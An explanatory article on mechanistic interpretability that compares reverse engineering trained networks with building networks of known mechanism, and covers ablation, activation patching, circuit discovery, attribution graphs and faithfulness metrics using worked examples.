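# Reverse-engineering neural networks versus building them with known mechanisms

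## Two ways to know how a network works

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains what a neural network does by its mechanism, meaning the parts inside the network, what each part computes, and how the parts combine to produce a behaviour. Most researchers in the field reverse-engineer networks. They take a network trained without a specified mechanism and infer one from what they find inside. Others construct networks whose mechanism, or the form it may take, they have fixed in advance.

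Reverse engineering has the advantage of studying networks that people use, or networks made the same way. But the true mechanism is unknown, so a plausible account can be wrong without anyone finding out. When researchers build a network, they know at least part of its mechanism and can check their account against it, but what they learn may not apply to networks produced by ordinary training.

### Inside a transformer

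A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Its weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In ordinary training, a computer starts with random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Because no person chooses the individual weights, training doesn't produce an explanation of how the network works.

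Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the design in terms of a residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that works as a shared channel between layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

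The layers alternate between two kinds. An attention layer holds several attention heads, each of which moves information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. Separate weights determine which tokens a head copies from and what it copies. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a bank of neurons that processes each token's stream on its own. After the last layer, an unembedding converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

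### Testing a claim about a mechanism

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain how to test such a claim, using the example of an imagined network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z. An outside observer can see only that its answers are right. Suppose a researcher proposes that the network first adds x and y and stores the sum at location L1, stores z at location L2, and then adds the two stored values.

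In this proposal, x + y is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. L1 and L2, with their incoming and outgoing connections, form a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), different papers use "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" for different quantities, which makes their results hard to compare.

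One way to test the proposal is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what depends on it. If L1 holds the sum as a plain number, setting L1 to zero on the input (1, 2, 3) should lower the output from 6 to 3. In real networks, researchers usually see only a drop in performance. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that such a drop shows that the behaviour depends on the component, but that several accounts of what the component does may fit it. The size of the drop is also hard to interpret, because later components can partly make up for the loss of an attention head.

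An interchange intervention is a stricter test because the proposal must predict an exact number. The researcher runs the network on one input but gives a chosen component the activation it has on another input. In the example, the network processes (1, 2, 3), but L1 receives the activation it would have on (4, 5, 6). If L1 holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

A single swap proves little, however. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so a network that held y + z at L1 instead of x + y would also output 12 (1 + 5 + 6). Taking the activation from (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two, because a network holding x + y still outputs 12 but one holding y + z outputs 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. Testing every pair is infeasible for large networks, so researchers test a random sample.

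### Uphill analysis, downhill invention

The idea that building a mechanism is easier than recovering one is older than interpretability research. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's 1984 book *Vehicles* describes imaginary machines that start as little more than a few sensors wired to motors. An onlooker might attribute their movements to aggression or love. Inventing such a machine is easier than working out its wiring from its movements, which Braitenberg called the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Emergent complexity* (Chialvo, 2008) quotes his reason, which is that someone analysing has to search for a path, while someone inventing can follow one.

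Braitenberg also held that an observer who never opens the box cannot determine the mechanism, even in principle, because there are "always many different mechanisms with identical behavior". Swarthmore's *Lab 4* (2007), a robotics exercise for students, quotes this line from the book. In the adding example, a network that adds y and z first gives exactly the same answers as one that adds x and y first.

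Interpretability researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, change any of them and run the network again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But they don't know what the numbers mean. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares them to a programmer who has a compiled program but not its source code. The weights correspond to the program's binary instructions, the architecture to the processor that runs them, the activations to the contents of memory, and neurons or directions in activation space to variables. Someone with only the binary has every instruction but no variable names, and must first work out where in memory one variable ends and the next begins.

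In Olah's comparison, most of the difficulty lies in finding the right units, which explains why "feature" is hard to define. Defining a feature as a property such as "contains a car" fits the everyday sense of the word but leaves out features that humans have no concept for. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units that a network's representation breaks into, but concedes that this is fuzzier. The standard procedure for reverse engineering also starts with the problem of finding units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides the procedure into three steps: decompose the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them, returning to an earlier step when a test fails.

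Building a machine is easier than analyzing one, but it does not guarantee understanding. In 1948 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby completed his Homeostat, which changed its own internal state until it became stable. According to LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering*, an experimenter could not tell what circuit the machine currently had without taking it apart. Ashby had designed the conditions under which the Homeostat settled, but he did not choose the resulting circuit. Constructed networks likewise differ in how much the builder decides and how much is left to training.

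### Three grades of construction

| Grade | Fixed in advance | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights written by hand or by a compiler | Every weight, and with it the whole mechanism | Nothing |
| Training towards a specified algorithm | The steps of the algorithm and the components that must carry them | The weights that carry out each step |
| Training under a constraint that aids reading | A limit on the network's form, such as the number of nonzero weights | The algorithm, and where in the network it sits |

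Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, produces networks of the strictest grade. A researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations match what transformer layers can do, and Tracr computes weights that carry it out. One example in *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a program that finds, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". In the compiled transformer, an MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1, and an attention head averages the marks. Each of the 14 dimensions of the residual stream has a label.

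People can also work out weights by hand. Papailiopoulos maintains a contest for the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy, and lists hand-coded entries separately from trained ones. A hand-coded entry is a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition, but it doesn't show that training would find those weights.

To train a network towards a specified algorithm, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the interchange intervention from a test into a training target. Their smallest example has two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should return true only when both are true. Two neurons sit in between. The algorithm assigns the first input to the first neuron and the second input to the second. With the starting weights, the neurons compute

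- first neuron: 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input
- second neuron: 0.05 × first input + 0.50 × second input

and the network returns true if the two activations add up to more than 1. All four answers are right, since only (true, true) gets over the threshold, with 1.05.

The mechanism is nevertheless wrong. When the network runs on (false, true), the second neuron's activation is 0.50. If we set the first neuron's activation to 0.45, its value on (true, false), both neurons stand for "true", so the algorithm returns true. But the network's total is 0.95, and it returns false. Six of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of two neurons) fail in this way, so the network's interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. After a single training update on the swap described above, all 32 swaps passed, and the network's answers to the four ordinary inputs stayed the same.

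Larger cases are harder. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to train transformers to match 30 compiled programs, using a stricter version of the same method. For 21 of the programs, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, so the researchers discarded it. Another program took too long to compile, leaving eight usable networks.

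The loosest grade specifies no algorithm. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections to trace. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Training still determined what the model did with those connections, and the researchers had to find and interpret the circuits afterwards. The constraint made this easier, because on simple tasks the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in such models, which was not possible in ordinary ones.

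Networks of this grade are therefore partly constructed and partly reverse-engineered. Such constraints do not always work. Many earlier attempts constrained activations instead of weights, and according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they tended to reduce performance without stopping concepts from overlapping in the same neurons.

### Internal and external validity

Choosing between reverse engineering and construction involves a tradeoff between internal and external validity, two terms from experimental methodology. A finding has internal validity if the stated mechanism is the one this network uses, and external validity if it also holds for the networks one cares about. Reverse engineering is weaker on internal validity and construction is weaker on external validity, but both routes have both problems to some degree.

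Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed for its evidence to single out one causal explanation. Typically, a paper reported a good score on some test, such as the effect of an ablation, and treated it as support for a causal claim. A further audit of 30 papers by two human coders found a similar pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. The audits show that readers of reverse-engineering work often cannot tell what would have to be true for a proposed mechanism to be right. They do not show that the mechanisms are wrong, and ten hand-picked papers are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

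Construction avoids this problem completely only when a person or a compiler sets every weight. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained to follow an algorithm using the original interchange method, and found that components outside the intended circuit could still affect the output. The method never intervened on those components, so training never penalized their effects. Gupta and colleagues added such a penalty, which brought the networks much closer to the intended circuit. Even a built network may therefore need checking before it is used as an answer key.

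Compiled networks do worst on external validity. Gupta and colleagues note that most of a Tracr network's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. Researchers suspect that trained networks do use superposition, representing many concepts in fewer neurons by overlapping them. A method that works on a Tracr network may therefore fail on an ordinary one. Weight-sparse transformers are closer to ordinary models because they learn from real code, but Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities because they are so inefficient to train and run.

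Reverse engineers often study unrepresentative networks too, because large ones are too hard to analyze. Elhage and colleagues limited their 2021 study to transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, when GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, had 96 layers and used both attention and MLPs. They expected some of their findings to carry over to larger models, but left the evidence for that to a later paper. Applying findings from a two-layer model to a 96-layer one needs separate justification, much as applying findings from a built network to a trained one does.

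## Reverse engineering a trained network, step by step

Reverse engineering a behaviour takes roughly five steps. A researcher chooses the behaviour and the inputs to study it on, chooses the units to describe the network in, and intervenes on those units to find which ones affect the behaviour. The researcher then proposes an algorithm that these units carry out, and derives predictions that could prove it wrong. Each early choice limits what the researcher can find later.

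### Choosing a behaviour and inputs

Researchers prefer to study behaviours they can score automatically and vary in a controlled way. One of the most studied is indirect object identification, in which a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the task suits interpretability because the right answer is a single token and researchers can swap names, places and objects within fixed templates.

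Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. Wang and colleagues tried to explain the gap between the two names' scores, so their analysis covers how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not why it expects a name at all.

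To narrow the question further, Wang and colleagues made a contrasting version of each sentence, with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John. The grammar stayed the same, but no name occurred twice. A component that only signals that a name comes next behaves the same way on both versions, so swapping its activation between them changes nothing and the analysis does not identify it. The method relies on the two versions differing in everything relevant to the behaviour and in little else.

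### Choosing the units

| Units | What they are | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | The network's own large components | Each has one role in this behaviour, whatever it does elsewhere |
| Neurons | Single units inside the MLP layers | A neuron doesn't mix unrelated jobs |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Directions that a second network learns from recorded activations | Each activation is a sum of a few meaningful directions |
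| Transcoder features | Units of a second network that imitates an MLP layer | The imitation works the same way inside as the original |
| Components of the weights | Simpler parts that add up to a weight matrix, such as waves of different frequencies | The researcher has found the right way to split the matrix |

Attention heads and neurons can be analyzed without extra training, but *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) argues that heads and layers play many unrelated roles in different texts, and that neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic disputed the claim about neurons in late 2026.

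Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to untangle such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that usually has many more features than the layer under study has neurons. For each token, it calculates how active every feature is, sets weak values to zero, and adds up the directions of the remaining features to rebuild the original activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes active features, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few at a time. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

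A list of active features describes the network's state at one point but doesn't explain how that state produces the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) points out that a sparse-autoencoder feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing one feature's effect on another through an MLP layer can therefore produce a circuit too large to analyze. A transcoder avoids this by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input. Its features replace the neurons, so researchers can calculate direct connections between features from the weights.

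Learned features may be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but they found none that was. Researchers often deal with this by grouping related features by hand, which takes time and relies on their judgement.

### Finding the units that matter

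The simplest ablation sets a unit to zero. Zero may not be a neutral value, because later components may rely on the unit's average activation. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced activations with their averages over the contrasting sentences.

Interchange interventions, which most papers on circuits call activation patching, do not show whether a head affects the answer directly or by changing what a later head does. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. They run the model on the original sentence but substitute the head's activation from the contrasting sentence only along the path to a chosen destination, such as the output scores. Other heads continue to receive the original activation. A large change then means the head affects that destination directly.

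Testing every connection by hand is slow, so Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It treats the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the value from the contrasting input and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below the researcher's threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit. Raising the threshold gives a smaller circuit. The order of the tests can also affect the result, because edges deleted earlier stay deleted during later tests.

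Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects instead of measuring them one by one. It runs the model once on each input and calculates the gradient, meaning how quickly the score changes as each activation changes. The estimate is

(activation on the contrasting input − activation on the original input) × gradient.

If a neuron's activation would rise from 2 to 5, and the score falls by 0.1 for each unit of increase, the estimated effect is −0.3. This assumes that the score changes at the same rate from 2 to 5. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists slow running times, approximation errors and the need for nonzero gradients among the weaknesses of existing automatic methods. It proposes calculating each component's contribution with a set of equations instead.

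These searches can also use features as units. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes feature circuits found automatically in GPT-2 small for closing brackets, continuing repeated sequences and indirect object identification. Each search returns a set of parts and connections, and a researcher still has to work out what each part computes.

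### Stating an algorithm and predicting from it

To assign a role to a unit, researchers look at the inputs that activate it, the weights that connect it to other units, and the output tokens whose scores it raises. Looking only at the inputs can lead to mistakes. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled arithmetic features from examples of text, they labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They could correct such errors by checking the features against all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. There is no comparable list of inputs for a feature that responds to harmful requests, for example.

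A complete algorithm has to specify the roles precisely enough to predict something the researcher did not use to find it. Examples include the network's output after an interchange intervention, its errors on an unusual kind of input, and its performance after everything outside the algorithm is removed.

### A complete case: addition modulo 113

Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on this task, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly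 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. By then the network must have had some general method of adding.

The method represents numbers as rotations, like a dial whose hand moves k/113 of a full turn each time the number increases by 1. At 113, the hand has made k complete turns and is back where it started, so numbers with the same remainder after division by 113 share a position. The network represents this position by the cosine and sine of the hand's angle, which are its horizontal and vertical coordinates. It does this for five values of k, called frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

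At k = 14, the positions are as follows.

- 50 moves the hand 700/113 turns, which leaves it at 70.1°.
- 80 moves it 1,120/113 turns, which leaves it at 328.1°.
- The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same position as 38.2°.
- 17 moves the hand 238/113 turns, which also leaves it at 38.2°.

The network has the coordinates and not the angles, so it cannot simply add the angles together. It uses two identities from school trigonometry, in which w stands for 2πk/113:

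cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 50 and 80, the first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. The attention and MLP layers compute these products approximately. The network then compares the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

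For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the final weights can store them. The score for c is a weighted sum of this quantity over the five frequencies.

When c = 17, a + b − c is 113. Each term is then the cosine of a whole number of turns, which is 1, so all five waves reach their maximum together. For any other c, a + b − c is not a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime, multiplying by k cannot produce a multiple of 113 either, so every term is below 1. The right answer therefore always has the highest score, provided the weights on the waves are positive.

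A single frequency would be enough in theory, but the margin would be tiny. At k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. The following table shows how the other frequencies separate 25 from the correct answer, 17, when all frequencies have equal weight.

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
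| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The answer 33 is one of the two closest competitors (the other is 1), and its score is only about half that of 17.

Nanda and colleagues first suspected such an algorithm because the embedding weights had sizeable components at only six of 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of those six. The activations of the heads and neurons also rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. Regular patterns alone don't establish how the network uses them, so the researchers then examined the weights.

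The weights from the neurons to the answer scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole matrix. Along each direction, the predicted cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activations. A simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency also explained more than 85% of the variation in activation for 433 of the 512 individual neurons.

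The researchers then used ablations to test whether the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores significantly increased the loss, a measure of error, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing at random among the 113 answers.

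The evidence is unusually strong because it covers the weights, the activations and every possible input, but the five-wave formula still doesn't describe the network exactly. Replacing the network's scores with the formula reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula is slightly better at the task than the network. The network also contains small components that aren't part of the algorithm and slightly impair the network's performance.

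Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could follow its development during training. They measured how well earlier versions of the network performed using only the five frequencies, and how badly they performed with those frequencies removed. The rotation mechanism began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, but accuracy on new pairs improved suddenly only after about 9,400 passes, as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorized answers. Someone looking only at test accuracy might have concluded that the network learned to add all at once.

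The analysis gave broadly similar results for networks with other depths and prime numbers. But according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues, who named the rotation method the "clock", found that some addition networks learn a different algorithm, which they called the "pizza", or run several algorithms in parallel.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

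Language models have far too many possible inputs for such a complete analysis. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how a language model identifies indirect objects. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt until then to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model from input to output. They treated attention heads as the units of analysis and worked backwards from the model's answer.

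Wang and colleagues first used path patching to find three heads in the later layers that directly raise the score of "Mary". These heads, which they called "name mover heads", read mostly from the token "Mary" and copy what they read. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed 1,000 names through the heads' weights. The name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

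The next task was to explain why the name movers read from "Mary" and not from "John". Path patching identified four heads in the middle layers. Swapping in their activations from the contrasting sentences made the name movers read more from "John", so these four heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition at the second "John". Together, the heads carry out a simple algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left.

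The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. When the researchers replaced every other head's output with its average, the circuit retained 87% of the gap between the two names' scores. But the MLP layers still ran normally in this test, and the researchers did not explain what those layers contribute. Ablating every MLP layer after the first left the model unable to do the task.

If the model uses this algorithm and finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this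 trick without knowing the circuit.

Unexpectedly, ablating all three name movers together reduced the score gap by only 5%, because other heads then performed the same function. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but the circuit still failed their hardest test of completeness.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the procedure to a model in commercial use. They used transcoder features instead of attention heads as the units and analysed one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method.

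1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLP neurons gives a replacement model.
2. Run the original model on a prompt. Keep its attention patterns fixed, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, so that the two models match exactly on this prompt.
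3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight that connects them. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as edges.
4. Remove the less important nodes. This typically reduces their number by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. Label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting hypothesis by changing those features in the original model.

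*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". To test whether the model uses this intermediate step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

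Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some findings were also less general than the best examples suggest. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, for instance, the researchers found planning features (features for possible rhymes that were active before the second line began) in only about half of the poems they investigated.

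Ameisen and colleagues measured coverage more formally on a smaller, 18-layer model. Without the error terms, their largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, which removed the easiest tokens. In one representative graph with the error terms included, 80% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by importance, came from features and input tokens rather than errors. Only 61% of the influence on the answer came from the prompt along paths that contained no error terms.

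Fixing the attention patterns creates a larger gap, because the graph then shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, where option B is 1945. The graph traces this answer to features marking the tokens that follow "B", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues consider their graphs "essentially useless" for behaviours that depend mainly on attention.

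Even in arithmetic, the results are less tidy than those from the small network. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one group of features to find the last digit, 5, and others to estimate the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph included the right features but did not fully specify what they compute.

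### Scale by late 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic released a library for generating attribution graphs on open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations, replicated and extended the method.

By November 2026, researchers were using AI agents to describe parts of networks much larger than GPT-2 small. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with about 35 billion parameters. Agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each neuron they tested. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Each description covers a single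 neuron, so a researcher would still have to combine the descriptions into an algorithm for each behaviour.

Famous circuits are now poor tests of whether an agent can reverse engineer a network, because an agent can evidently give much of the right answer without examining the network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit written by OpenAI's GPT-5, which cites the "canonical heads" from earlier publications. GPT-5 describes the name movers correctly but credits their discovery to Anthropic, though Wang and colleagues discovered them at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

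Two of the largest groups in the field have given up complete reverse engineering as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had switched to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also moved away from fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words.

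## Checking that a recovered circuit is the one the network uses

Wang and colleagues' circuit retained 87% of the gap between the two names' scores, but that figure alone doesn't establish that GPT-2 small uses the circuit. Another set of heads might perform equally well, or the same heads might carry out a different algorithm than the one proposed. Researchers have developed tests for both possibilities, but a wrong explanation can pass many of them.

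### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole network after a researcher ablates everything outside it. It is complete if it contains every component the network uses for the behaviour, including backups, and minimal if it contains nothing else.

These criteria give different results in networks with redundant parts. Suppose heads A and B can each compute the right answer, and the network needs only one of them to answer correctly. A third head, C, has no effect.

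- A alone is faithful, because it answers correctly with B and C ablated. But it is incomplete. If the researcher ablates A too, the circuit has nothing left and fails, while the full network without A still answers correctly through B.
- A and B together are complete and minimal. Ablating B changes nothing while A works, but causes a failure once A is gone, so B belongs in the circuit.
- A, B and C together are not minimal, because ablating C never changes anything, whichever other heads are missing.

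To test completeness, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the full network and compare the results, which should match for every possible set of removed components. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tried only some of them, including sets that a search algorithm picked to make the mismatch as large as possible. The circuit failed the test on the sets from the search.

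### One circuit, several scores

Researchers usually report faithfulness as a percentage:

(score with everything outside the circuit ablated ÷ score of the full network) × 100.

This percentage depends on what replaces the ablated activations. For example, a network's score might be max(0, a + b − 4), where a comes from a component inside the proposed circuit and b from a component outside it. On the input under study, a is 5 and b is 3, so the full network scores 4. On two contrasting inputs, b is 5 and −3. Resample ablation, in the table below, replaces an activation with its value on another input.

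| Ablation | Value used for b | Score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Mean of the contrasting inputs | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Resample from the first contrasting input | 5 | 6 | 150% |
| Resample from the second contrasting input | −3 | 0 | 0% |

The two resample ablations average 75%. The same circuit in the same network can therefore score 25%, 50% or 75%.

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including what is the same on every input. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant across the contrasting inputs, which in the indirect-object task includes the signal that a name comes next. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the source of that signal, and mean ablation to those who don't.

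Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit in several ways. The original score of 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads at particular tokens. Ablating the connections between components instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores. Resample ablation generally gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token also lowered the scores. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

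Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as particular connections at particular tokens. Miller and colleagues got one of their most worrying results when they tested the version closest to that description, ablating everything except those connections at those tokens. The median score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did.

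Scores also varied between sentences, even with a fixed method. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the network on average while being much too strong on some sentences and much too weak on others.

Even in a compiled network, whose mechanism researchers know exactly, which connections count as part of the circuit depends on the ablation they choose. In the Tracr network that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", one connection carries information about token positions to the attention head. This information is the same for every text. Zero ablation removes it, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another text, so the connection does not count.

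In trained networks, this choice can determine whether a group of neurons appears to matter. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that seemed important for answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions.

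But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their activations from other questions about capitals, the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model depended on an almost constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that this signal carried information about any particular capital. The common control of comparing against random neurons would not have revealed this.

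### Causal scrubbing and accumulated errors

In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In an ordinary interchange intervention, researchers change something that is important according to the explanation and check whether the output changes as predicted. In causal scrubbing, they make every change that should be harmless according to the explanation and check that the output stays the same.

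For example, in the adding network from earlier, the proposal is that L1 holds x + y and L2 holds z. For the input (1, 2, 3), the researcher can therefore replace L1's activation with its activation on any input where x + y is 3, such as (0, 3, 8), and L2's activation with its activation on any input where z is 3, such as (7, 5, 3). The output is still 6 if the proposal is right, but becomes 11 + 7 = 18 if L1 holds y + z and L2 holds x. In a deeper network, the researcher repeats the replacement at each earlier step and uses activations from random inputs for components that the explanation leaves out.

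The full procedure treats every path from input to output separately. According to Miller and colleagues, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the test is often impractical.

An explanation can also pass causal scrubbing when it is too vague. Suppose the researcher proposes only that L1 depends on x and y, without saying how. L1's activations can then be replaced only with activations from inputs that have the same x and y, so the output stays at 6. The proposal passes even though it omits that L1 keeps only the sum. An explanation in which every component depends on the whole input cannot fail, because it allows no replacements.

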